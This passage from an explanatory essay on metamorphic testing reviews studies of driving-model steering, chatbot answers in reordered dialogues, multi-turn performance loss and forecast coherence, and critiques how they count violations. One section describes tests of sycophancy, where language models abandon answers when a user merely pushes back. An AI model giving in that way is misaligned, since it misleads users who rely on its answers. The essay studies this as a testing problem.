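| Snow, with a car ahead | 75.9% / 35.8% | 75.8% / 15.0% | 70.8% / 1.7% |

Chauffeur's failure rate is 75.9% for the blue car, the grey car and all five strengths of snow. This is almost certainly the maximum possible, with every eligible image counted as a failure. The percentages are shares of all 5,615 images. Luu and colleagues' total of 19,420 undesirable cases for Chauffeur in the first series fits this, since it is 43.2% of eight positions times 5,615. Curved stretches make up 24.1% of the images and seem to be ineligible, which leaves 75.9%.

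This is expected with a threshold of zero, because any difference counts, even one in the last decimal place, and a neural network rarely returns exactly the same number for two different images. At this threshold, the result for colour and snow, which Luu and colleagues call their most effective series, mostly shows that the image had changed.

The position series need a different baseline, because only a deviation towards the pasted car counts as undesirable there. If a model's steering changed at random whenever the car moved, about half of the changes would be towards the car, so about 38% of all images would count as undesirable. The six overall figures at zero are fairly close to this chance level, ranging from 35.5% to 47.8%. Individual positions differ from it much more. With a car ahead, 200 pixels to the left, Rambo reaches 62.9%, or about five out of six straight-road images. With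 a car 300 pixels to the right, it gets 19.5%.

Measuring from the centred car can also count steering that seems reasonable as a failure. Suppose a model steers slightly right, at −0.10, to avoid a car straight ahead, and goes straight, at 0, when the car is well over to the left. The second response is 0.10 further left than the first, which is the reference, so M is 0.025 and the test records undesirable steering towards the car, even though the model never steered left.

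The results at 0.02 are more useful, especially the one for colour. Changing the car from red to blue moved Chauffeur's steering by more than two degrees in 26.6% of all images, or 35% of those on straight roads. The same change moved Rambo's steering that much in 0.0% of images and Autumn's in 0.5%, or about 28 images. All three models were tested on the same images with the same threshold, so a bad threshold or an unconvincing pasted car can't easily explain the gap. Chauffeur does seem to react to the colour of cars. Autumn hardly does, so the worked example, which uses Autumn, shows something rare for that model.

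From the lightest snow to the heaviest, Chauffeur's rates were 38.6%, 38.8%, 33.7%, 33.2% and 34.6%. The rates stayed roughly flat as the snow got heavier, although they should have risen if snow itself were the problem. This suggests that Chauffeur reacts more to the presence of the effect than to its strength, and possibly to something artificial about the effect. A single pair of images, one with snow and one without, could not have shown this.

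The position series also revealed a hazard at 200 pixels left of centre, where a car sits on the line between the two directions of traffic. When that car was oncoming, Autumn's steering was undesirable in 21.9% of images and Rambo's in 13.4%, each model's highest rate in the series. Luu and colleagues conclude that all three models have trouble there, but Chauffeur's rate at that position, 12.4%, is a little below its average for the series.

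It is hard to tell how much harm a two-degree difference does. Compared with the human driver, the three models have a root mean square error of 0.092 to 0.101 on this scale, so a difference of 0.08 is smaller than their usual error. Luu and colleagues looked through the generated images to check that they were realistic, but they counted violations using the metric alone, and no one confirmed that the steering was dangerous. The 5,615 images also come from driving footage, in which neighbouring images are nearly identical, so a hundred violations in a row may be one failure that lasted a few seconds.

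Some of the models also use earlier images, which further complicates testing. According to *DeepTest*, Chauffeur uses features from 100 consecutive earlier images, and Rambo uses the differences among three consecutive images. If a tester pastes a car into the current image but not the earlier ones, these models react to a car that suddenly appears.

### The missing count

Luu and colleagues conclude that SMART finds undesirable behaviours "on top of those already detected by existing techniques". To support this, they would need to report how many images pass the ordinary pair checks but fail the series check *at the same tolerance*, and they don't. The tolerance of 0.12 appears only in the worked example, and the results include no pair-check rates at any tolerance.

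The count would take little extra work, because the framework already computes the steering angles for the empty road and for every pasted car when it calculates f − s. It would be the number of cases, across all images and colours, where |f − s| ≤ 0.08 for both cars but |f₁ − f₂| > 0.08. The count might be large for Chauffeur, but it can't be for Rambo and Autumn, at least for colour, because they fail the series check on less than 1% of images.

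Until someone does this, the percentages in the table don't measure a gain over pair checks, because they count everything the follow-up comparison catches, including anything the pair checks would also have caught.

### Seventy-five relations, all of them pairs

In November 2025 Liu and colleagues, including three of the four people who developed SMART, extended the approach to 75 relations. These fall into 18 patterns: six about objects on the road, six about the environment and six that combine the two. They used the same models and the same 5,615 images.

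The form of the relations changed. Each of the 75 now names one source input and one follow-up input, such as (red car, blue car), (light rain, heavy rain) or (dog, kangaroo). The relations no longer include the empty road, so there is no s to cancel out. The comparisons are much the same as before, but the relations now show directly that each comparison is between two inputs, as it always was.

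The measure also changed, from a quarter of the difference between the two angles to half of it. Liu and colleagues kept 0.02 as their default threshold, arguing that the earlier study had shown it to be a fair setting. But under the new measure, that threshold corresponds to a difference of one degree instead of two, so the new violation rates are higher than they would have been under the old one. They don't report how much higher.

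For Chauffeur it comes close to doing so, because it reports the average rate over all relations at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Difference in steering | Average violation rate, Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 degrees | 37.8% |
| 0.02 | 1 degree | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 degrees | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 10 degrees | 0.4% |

At the old threshold of two degrees, the average would lie between 22.0% and 7.3%. The same model has a serious problem or almost none on the same images, depending on the threshold the tester chooses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and point out that a high threshold gives a more reliable estimate because the remaining differences are large. They translate the 0.4% into about 2,000 undesirable responses "over the total of 5615 input scenarios", which sounds like more than a third. But 75 relations on 5,615 images make about 421,000 groups, and 0.4% of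 those is roughly 1,700.

(The degrees in the table assume the plain half-difference. For colour and many other relations, the study actually lists a different measure, a constant γ minus half the difference, which is largest when the two angles are identical. Taken literally, it would penalize a model for treating red and blue cars alike. Since the discussion treats a low rate as a sign of robustness, this is presumably a slip.)

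The extra relations revealed a weakness in Rambo, which would have seemed safer than Chauffeur if only colour had been tested. At the default threshold, changing a red car to a blue one gave Chauffeur a violation rate of 36.0%, and changing it to a white one gave 21.6%. The other two models, including Rambo, stayed at about 5% or lower. But Rambo was the most sensitive to rain, with violation rates of 35.3% when light rain became medium and 51.5% when it became heavy.

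Darkness shows what an ordered series is good for. Starting from slightly dark images, Liu and colleagues darkened them in four steps, and Chauffeur's violation rates were 2.3%, 3.1%, 4.2% and 45.2%. The model copes with gathering gloom and then fails abruptly at the last step. Rambo's rates rose more gradually, from 1.1% through 8.9% and 29.6% to 58.7%. With only the first and last images, a tester would see that both models fail in complete darkness and miss the difference between them. (It is debatable whether steering ought to stay the same in complete darkness, when the camera has no road to show. The steps before that are the more interesting ones.)

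Rates that rise along a series don't necessarily show a fault in the model, because every level is compared with the same mild starting point. The further an image is from that point, the more the steering will tend to differ, even in a model that responds smoothly and sensibly. The rates also don't always rise. Liu and colleagues write that heavier rain led to less desirable behaviour, but with a car ahead, Chauffeur's rates were 30.5% for light rain, 41.8% for medium and 34.3% for heavy.

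After a jump like Chauffeur's in the dark, the obvious next step is to test a few more levels between the last two, but in SMART the tester fixes the steps in advance. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that metamorphic results usually have little influence on which tests are chosen next, and proposes using them to guide the search.

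### Newer driving systems

The Udacity models are about a decade old and control only steering. Most drivers would brake when a car appears close ahead, but these models cannot. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the testing method than for judging today's driving software.

*A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Autonomous Vehicle's Decisions* (Luu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the SMART study, adds a test of Autoware, an open-source system that handles the whole driving task, in one typical hazardous scenario. Luu, Liu and colleagues report that the tests revealed dangerous flaws in how Autoware keeps a safe distance. A single run is enough to reveal a gap that is too small, if the tester knows how large it should be. An ordered series of runs can also show the conditions under which the gap shrinks.

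*Txt2Sce* (2025), which builds driving scenarios from written reports, used variants of a scenario in much this way. When Autoware started in the opposite lane, facing the right way, it went into an endless loop and never moved off. On wet roads it sometimes applied high throttle and a large steering angle together, so the front wheels slipped and the car didn't move. A single run is enough to show either failure, but comparing variants helped the experimenters trace the cause, because other starting positions worked.

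Other recent work compares complete runs in pairs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that the car should slow down when day changes to night. Another of its relations is that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when more road users join the scene. This is doubtful as a general rule, since a new road user might be in the car's path. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that relations needn't be complete or perfect to be useful in testing. Imperfect relations can help find suspicious cases, but they can't prove a fault. *META²V2V* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to several self-driving vehicles that share data by radio, and disturbs the shared data in four controlled ways.

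*AutoMT* is unusual in having asked people whether the violations it found were real. It uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations, for example that a car approaching an intersection should slow down when a red light is added. Image and video generators then produce the follow-ups. More than half failed automatic checks, mostly because the requested change wasn't properly visible. The experimenters showed 118 of those that passed to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the driving system's response was reasonable.

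The drivers and the relations agreed in 66.2% of cases. Both indicated a violation in 29.3% of all cases, and only the relation did in another 14.8%, which makes the precision about 66%. In 19%, only the drivers saw a violation, so the relations missed about two in five of the responses that drivers objected to. These figures are rough because the drivers often disagreed among themselves. In one of the misses, a red light was added and the car slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop. In one of the false alarms, snow was added and the car kept its speed, which the drivers found acceptable.

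These studies treat snow in opposite ways because they test different outputs. The steering tests require the angle to stay the same when it snows, since the road still goes the same way. *AutoMT* requires the speed to fall. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (November 2026), a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also requires a change. It added rain, fog or snow to driving scenes and found that the models' decisions often stayed the same, even when visibility became much worse. Snow had less effect than rain or fog. The models answered consistently when a question was merely reworded, but often went wrong when it was negated, and could confuse whether a vehicle should stop with whether it should *not* stop.

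## Testing whole conversations

The order of the test images affected the steering checks only if a model carried something over from one image to the next. A chatbot has to carry things over, because the answer to "How old is he?" depends on whether the user just asked about Alex or Bob. The language model behind the chatbot usually stores nothing between messages, so each time the user writes, the chatbot's software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. An early mistake by the model therefore becomes part of the input for every later reply.

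The number of turns needed to cause a failure can differ from the number of answers needed to prove it. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong only when two particular questions come before it. Causing the failure takes three turns, and so three executions. But a tester who knows the right answer to the third question can prove the failure from the third reply alone. This is still a per-input check, with the whole conversation as the input.

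### Rearranging a dialogue

Earlier metamorphic tests of chatbots mostly changed the characters, words or sentences within a question. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) leaves each question as it is and changes what comes before it. It starts from CoQA, a public dataset of dialogues in which one person asks another a series of questions about a short text, with a reference answer for every question.

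1. A program shuffles the questions, deletes some of them or repeats some of them. These three operations, alone and in combination, give seven altered versions of each dialogue.
2. A language model rewrites each question so that it makes sense by itself, once for the original dialogue and once for the altered one. "How old is he?" may become "How old is Alex?" in one and "How old is Bob?" in the other. The model also answers both rewritten questions. If the questions and answers are similar enough on average, the program treats the question as still asking for the same fact.
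3. The chatbot under test goes through the altered dialogue and answers every question.
4. The program applies whichever of four relations fit.

Two of the relations judge a single answer, and two judge a group:

- *Context-preserving*: if the question still asks for the same fact, the answer must resemble the reference answer.
- *Context-altering*: if the question now asks for something else, or no longer makes clear what it asks for, the answer must not resemble the reference answer.
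- *Inner-group consistency*: wherever a question still asks for the same fact, all the answers to it must resemble one another.
- *Inter-group divergence*: an answer given where the question asks for the original fact must not resemble an answer given where it doesn't.

In an invented article, Alex, aged 24, wins a race ahead of Carl, and Alex's trainer is Bob, aged 51. The questions in the original dialogue are "Who won the race?" (Alex), "Who trained him?" (Bob) and "How old is he?" (51). The two altered orders below come from an illustration by Guo and colleagues, and the system's answers are made up.

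| Altered dialogue | Question | Still asks for the same fact? | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Who won the race? | Yes | Alex |
| Shuffled | How old is he? | No, "he" is now Alex | 51 |
| Shuffled | Who trained him? | Yes | Bob |
| Shuffled, one repeated | Who trained him? | No, "him" could be anyone | Unclear |
| Shuffled, one repeated | How old is he? | Yes, "he" is the trainer | 51 |
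| Shuffled, one repeated | Who won the race? | Yes | Alex |
| Shuffled, one repeated | Who trained him? | Yes | Carl |

The system makes two mistakes, which cause four violations. In the shuffled dialogue it gives Bob's age, 51, instead of Alex's, and at the end of the other dialogue it names Carl as the trainer. The wrong age breaks the context-altering relation, because 51 is the old reference answer. It also breaks inter-group divergence, because the system answers 51 in both dialogues although the questions are about different people. "Carl" breaks the context-preserving relation, because the reference answer is Bob, and inner-group consistency, because the system answered Bob in the shuffled dialogue.

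The group relations revealed no extra mistakes here. But without reference answers, they would be the only two checks left, and they would still have revealed both mistakes.

The context-altering relation is a weaker check than a reference answer for the new question. If the system had said that Alex was 90, it would have passed, since 90 isn't 51. The relation can also be unfair. Bob is the only trainer in the article, so many readers would answer "Bob" when the dialogue opens with "Who trained him?", but a system that did the same would break the relation.

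### Reference answers inside the relations

Guo and colleagues describe the context-preserving relation as agreement between the system's answers in the original and altered dialogues, but their formula compares the answer in the altered dialogue with the dataset's reference answer. *DeepTest* made the same substitution when it used the human driver's steering angle. The context-altering relation also uses the reference answer, as the one answer the system must not give. Both relations therefore check one input at a time and need the labelled answers that metamorphic testing is supposed to do without.

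The other two relations don't need them, and they do compare outputs. But although they apply to groups of any size, neither ever needs more than two answers to prove a violation. Inner-group consistency looks at the least similar pair in the group and requires that

min cos(o₁, o₂) ≥ ε

where o₁ and o₂ range over the answers, cos is their similarity and ε is the threshold. The least similar pair passes exactly when every pair passes, so this is a set of pair checks. Inter-group divergence works the same way with the most similar pair.

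Two answers can both match the reference answer and still fail to match each other because of how similarity is measured. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. An earlier version of the study sets the similarity threshold ε at 0.6, which allows an angle of up to about 53 degrees. Two answers on opposite sides of the reference answer can then be about 106 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.28. The tolerances add up, as they did in the steering tests. To rule out such cases, the check against the reference answer would need a threshold of about 0.89. When a group violation arises this way, both answers have already passed as correct, so they may well differ only in wording.

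### Where the 164% comes from

Guo and colleagues compared MORTAR with two older methods that work on one question at a time. They tested eight systems using 500 CoQA dialogues with 7,983 questions. Six of the systems are built on open models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and the other two on GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.

METAL, a 2024 framework by Hyun, Guo and Babar, makes small changes to a question's wording, such as adding a word or substituting a synonym. QAAsker, which Chen, Jin and Xie published in 2021, turns a question and its answer into a new question whose answer should follow from the old one. For example, it turns "What was he doing before his death?" and the answer "returning from a convenience store" into "When was he returning from a convenience store?", for which the expected answer is "his death". GPT-5 correctly replied with the date, but QAAsker counted this as a bug.

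The headline result is that MORTAR detects 164% more bugs than METAL. These "bugs" are violations in the terms used here, since people checked only a sample. The averages per system are as follows (some of the baselines' figures follow from the ratios that the study reports):

| | QAAsker | METAL | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2,704 | 6,470 | 17,109 |
| Checks | about 9,800 | 24,803 | 57,010 |
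| Violations per check | 27.6% | 26.1% | 30.0% |
| Violations per altered dialogue | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Precision, from 120 violations per method | 49.2% | 60.8% | 75.8% |

MORTAR reports 2.64 times as many violations as METAL, mostly because it makes 2.30 times as many checks. Each check is only 1.15 times as likely to report a violation (2.30 × 1.15 ≈ 2.64). MORTAR makes more checks because it runs seven altered versions of each dialogue where METAL runs four, and because it can use the same answer in several relations. Per altered dialogue, it reports 1.51 times as many violations as METAL.

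An earlier version of the study, on six systems, reported that MORTAR found over 150% more violations per test case than METAL. Both methods had about 2,000 altered dialogues, but MORTAR made 36,908 checks and METAL made 14,665. This explains nearly all of the difference, because the share of checks that reported a violation was almost the same, at 62.0% and 61.2%.

Precision counts in MORTAR's favour. If the samples are representative, about 13,000 of its violations per system are real faults, against about 3,900 for METAL, which is a lead of 230%. Per check, MORTAR finds a real fault 22.7% of the time and METAL 15.9%. One likely reason is that MORTAR never touches the wording of a question. METAL turned "What is a gene?" into "What is Pear a gene?", and the chatbot explained the genes of fruit. (The count of real faults does include correct answers that were much too long, because the systems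 had instructions to be brief.)

#### What the group relations add

Guo and colleagues removed the relations one at a time to see how much each contributes. The number of violations fell by 53.4% without the context-preserving relation, 23.9% without the context-altering relation, 11.6% without inner-group consistency, and 11.1% without inter-group divergence. These decreases add up to 100%, so each violation belongs to exactly one relation, and a wrong answer that breaks three relations counts as three violations.

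The two group relations, which compare the system's answers with one another, therefore supplied about 23% of the violations, or some 3,900 per system. Without them, MORTAR would still have reported about 13,200 violations per system, or 104% more than METAL instead of 164% more.

Even the 23% overstates what judging answers together adds, because an answer that breaks a group relation has often already broken a single-answer relation, as in the race example. A more useful figure would be the number of faults that *only* a group relation exposed, but the study doesn't report it.

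#### Old bugs and new ones

In the same study, about 32% of violations concern questions that the system had already got wrong in the original dialogue. Another 54% concern questions that it had answered correctly in a dialogue where it got something else wrong, and 14% come from dialogues that it had answered perfectly. So the original test didn't reveal about two thirds of the violations. For METAL, that share is 58%.

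A tester checking one answer at a time could have found most of these new bugs by using the reference answers in the altered dialogues, as MORTAR itself does. There are about 11,600 new violations per system. Even if all 3,900 group violations were among them, at least 7,700, or two thirds, would come from comparing one answer with a reference answer. The changed conversations exposed these violations, which is a real advantage over running only the original dialogues, but the advantage comes from the extra inputs.

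MORTAR's new violations are also more varied than METAL's. Of the original questions behind them, 42.3% were exposed by neither baseline, compared with 26.9% for METAL and 32.9% for QAAsker. Some of this gap is also to be expected, because MORTAR makes more than twice as many checks and so has more chances to find something the others miss.

#### A surprising score for GPT-5

GPT-5 produced 11,773 violations, slightly more than the 11,262 from the best small open model. Context-altering violations were the largest group for both models. Guo and colleagues suggest that large models may still struggle when the context changes.

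Another explanation is that a strong model guesses well. Given "Who trained him?" and an article that mentions one trainer, it answers with the obvious name, which is a failure under the relation. The check in step 2 is also sometimes wrong. In a sample of 141 questions labelled by hand, about a fifth of those it marked as changed had not changed, though the figures imply that only about 25 questions in the sample had. The precision of 75.8% is for all eight systems together, and the precision for GPT-5 alone could be lower.

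Setting GPT-5 nano to high reasoning effort reduced its violations by only about 13% and increased its output tokens more than eightfold.

### The same problem in one message or in five

When a system answers a question wrongly in a shuffled dialogue, it may have lost track of the conversation, or the question may be hard to understand in its new place. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations by giving a model the same information in different ways.

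One of their problems is about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long until there are 60? Eight melt in an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is 5 hours. The experimenters cut the problem into five pieces. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and the others supply the sister he is fighting, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. Each model then gets the problem in three forms:

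- the original problem in one message;
- the five pieces as a list in one message;
- one piece per message, with a reply from the model after each.

The list is a clever control for the wording. If splitting up the problem had lost information or made it awkward to read, the model would do badly on the list too, so when it does well on the list and badly over five messages, the wording didn't cause the failure.

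In the conversations, a small language model plays the user and decides which piece to reveal next. The model being tested can easily go wrong if it answers too early. If the melting is revealed last, the earlier pieces all suggest 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, and the model then has to abandon an answer it has already explained.

The main experiment covers 600 tasks of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. It tested fifteen models, running each task ten times in each form. Two models were not tested on the summaries because the documents were too long for them. The experiment ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. On average, scores were 39% lower when the pieces came one at a time than when the model got the original problem. When the pieces came in a list, models kept 95.1% of their original score.

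The detailed results support these figures. Averaging the 15 models gives a drop of 39.0% and a figure of 95.8% for the list, which is slightly better than the reported number. The introduction also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is harder to reconcile with the results, where the average score over all the tasks falls from about 66 to about 40 out of 100.

Most of the loss comes from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs on a task (the 90th percentile of its ten scores) with its bad runs (the 10th). In conversation, the good runs were only about 15% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, from about 24 points to 50. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero made single-message answers much more consistent but left a gap of around 30 points in conversations. A tester who runs each conversation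 once could therefore easily misjudge a model.

Splitting a task across two messages can be enough to make a model's results much less consistent. In a smaller experiment with 31 longer tasks, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with the task split into two pieces, and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces has little effect once there are at least two, but this fits GPT-4o mini's results better than GPT-4o's.

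The scoring favours the conversations, because a model can make an attempt after every message and gets credit for its best one, whereas in the single-message forms it gets one attempt. But real users don't usually give one fact at a time, and Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled stress test.

They also tried ending the conversation with a message that lists all the pieces again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with the pieces spread out, 76.6 with the reminder, and 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contains everything the model needs in both of the last two cases, so the earlier exchange must account for the other 14 points. In the published version, the reminder also tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. The practical advice is to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message.

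An evaluator can detect any of these failures without a joint check, by scoring the model's answers against the task's own standard, as for a single prompt. The purpose of comparing the three forms is to find out why the model failed.

### Newer models

The models in the original experiment are from 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder says the new tests compare spread-out pieces with the list, and the original loss measured that way would have been roughly 36%.

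Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. The scores of GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, fell by 13.7 points out of 100 when the information came in pieces. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B 22.4. The newer models do better, but they still lose points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues score only the final answer and set the temperature to zero. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, lost about 28 points in the earlier study.

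They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its last answer worse. In finished conversations, they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. Replacements as long as the original replies gave nearly the same result on a smaller sample, so the benefit didn't come just from shortening the conversation.

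The small average probably combines effects in both directions, since an earlier reply can contain useful work as well as mistakes. To find harmful replies, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which spreading out the information had hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some would probably have gone better on a second run anyway, because they were chosen for having gone badly, and testing about six replies in each gave them several chances to improve.

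Systems that look things up before answering can also fail when a question is spread over several messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, split 750 factual questions into pieces and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with several document retrieval methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, by 16.3% when it used only the latest one, and by 17% without any retrieval.

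Here the comparison with the list is especially useful because it separates two failures that need different remedies and that a tester couldn't tell apart from the final wrong answer alone. Some systems lost much of their score even when the pieces came as a list, because the new wording made the search find worse documents. Others found the right documents during the conversation but failed to combine them. Repeating earlier information nearly closed the gap for some retrieval methods, which it hadn't done for models without retrieval in the original study.

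Falling scores are harder to interpret without a matched single-message version of the test. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. The conversation may have confused the models, but patients' follow-up questions may also be harder than their opening ones. A tester could separate these two explanations by rewriting each follow-up so that it makes sense by itself, as MORTAR does, and asking it in a new chat.

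### Answers that change under pressure

A user can also change a chatbot's answer by insisting, without adding any information. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated user who keeps pushing back over several turns. It records the turn at which a model first gives in and how often the model changes its position. Giving in was common among the 17 models tested, although larger models and models trained to reason resisted better.

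Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1932, the user replies "I don't think so", and the chatbot switches to 1934. Even someone who doesn't know the date can conclude that at least one answer is wrong. (A single answer, even with the right date to hand, can't show that the chatbot *gave in*, because it might have believed the wrong date all along.)

The relation "the answer must not change" is safe to use only if the user has offered no new evidence. If the user mentions a photograph of the opening ceremony dated 1934, the chatbot may be right to change its answer. As with any invariance check, a chatbot that never changes its answer passes, even if the answer is wrong.

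To show that the pressure caused the change, a tester also needs a control conversation in which the user says something neutral at the same point, such as "Thanks, please give me the date again." If the answer changes just as often there, the model's answer was unstable even without pressure. The tester needs to run both versions several times, as with the swapped names on résumés.

Longer conversations can also show whether a chatbot keeps switching between answers. If it says 1932, then 1934, then 1932 again, a tester needs all three answers to see that it changed its answer and then changed it back. Comparing only the first and last would show no problem, even though the user may have stopped reading after the second.

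## Testing sets of answers for logical and probabilistic coherence

Somebody could look up when the bridge opened to settle which of the chatbot's answers was wrong, but a forecast can't be checked that way. If a chatbot gives a mayor a 60% chance of re-election next year, no reference answer exists until the vote, and even a defeat wouldn't show that 60% was a bad estimate. A tester can still ask several logically linked questions and check whether the answers fit together.

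### A sure profit from three answers

Suppose a chatbot gives these probabilities in three separate conversations:

- A, the mayor wins re-election: 0.6
- B, turnout is above half: 0.5
- A and B both happen: 0.05

No two of these answers conflict. The first two leave the overlap open, and 0.05 is lower than either of them, as the chance of both events must be. But all three together imply

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.05

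and no probability can exceed 1.

A trader could make money from this. Treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The trader sells the chatbot a bet on A for 0.60 and a bet on B for 0.50, and buys a bet on both from it for 0.05. That brings in 1.05 at the start, and the trader then owes at most 1:

| What happens | Trader pays out | Trader receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
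| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if some probability distribution fits them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that such probabilities are coherent exactly when they allow no Dutch book. Looking for a sure profit is therefore a complete test of coherence for the questions asked, and the tester doesn't need to know how the events turn out.

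Raising the third answer to 0.10 would remove the sure profit here, and so would lowering the first to 0.55.

### How many answers each relation needs

Most tests use a few standard relations. The last column gives the number of answers a tester has to compare, although fewer are sometimes enough to reveal a gross error.

| Relation | What must hold | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 2 |
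| Monotonicity | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 2 |
| Conjunction, upper limit | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 2 |
| Conjunction, lower limit | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 3 |
| Disjunction, lower limit | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) | 2 |
| Disjunction, upper limit | P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B) | 3 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 3 |
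| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 4 |
| Exactly one of k outcomes happens | The k probabilities add up to 1 | k |
| Transitivity of preferences | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 3 |

The mayor example breaks the lower limit for conjunction, which requires at least 0.10 for both events.

Larger sets are harder to check. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events can combine in about a million ways, and Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that deciding whether probabilities for such a set are fully coherent is NP-complete. Tests therefore tend to use many small groups.

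The comparison is fair only if the model has the same information for every question. A forecaster that searches the web may find a new poll after answering the first of two questions, so both answers can be reasonable even though they are inconsistent.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how to test a system that is better at its task than any human. They described their approach as a kind of metamorphic testing and tried it first on chess.

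Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change its rating. Fluri and colleagues compared the ratings of 200,000 such positions with those of each position's seven rotations and reflections. In 0.6% of cases the ratings differed by more than 0.25, and in 0.02% by more than 0.75. Having the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold.

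For forecasting they wrote 380 questions in 1,220 variants and put them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table gives the share of "strong" violations, those that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase (same question, new wording) | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time, as in sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
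| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance differences between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing failures as models improve.

The scoring weakens that conclusion. For negation, a strong violation means that the sum of the two answers differs from 1 by more than 0.20. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference above 0.04 counts. A tighter limit makes some sense because products of probabilities are smaller than the probabilities themselves, but it makes the two violation rates hard to compare.

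In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail on the real record but approved it on an altered, worse record.

### Ten checks on one scale

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaced the separate scores with a common one and automated the rest of the test:

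1. The experimenters collect questions whose outcomes are already known but lie beyond the models' training data. They used 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.
2. GPT-4o turns these into linked groups. One question yields a pair, the question and its opposite, while two questions can yield four: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". A model also rates how relevant the questions are to each other, to avoid combinations such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
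3. Another model call rejects faulty groups, for instance if the small print of the "opposite" question isn't really the opposite.
4. The forecaster answers each question separately.
5. A program scores each group.

Of the ten checks, three compare two answers, four compare three answers, and three compare four answers. With 500 groups per check, a full test of one forecaster takes about 15,000 executions if no answer is reused.

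The score, which they call the *arbitrage metric*, is again a guaranteed profit, but in a different kind of market. The market opens with the forecaster's probabilities as prices, and a trader may move each price. If the event happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one. If it doesn't, the same formula applies to 1 minus each price. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee across all possible outcomes. For a question with probability p and its opposite with probability q, it comes to

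V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

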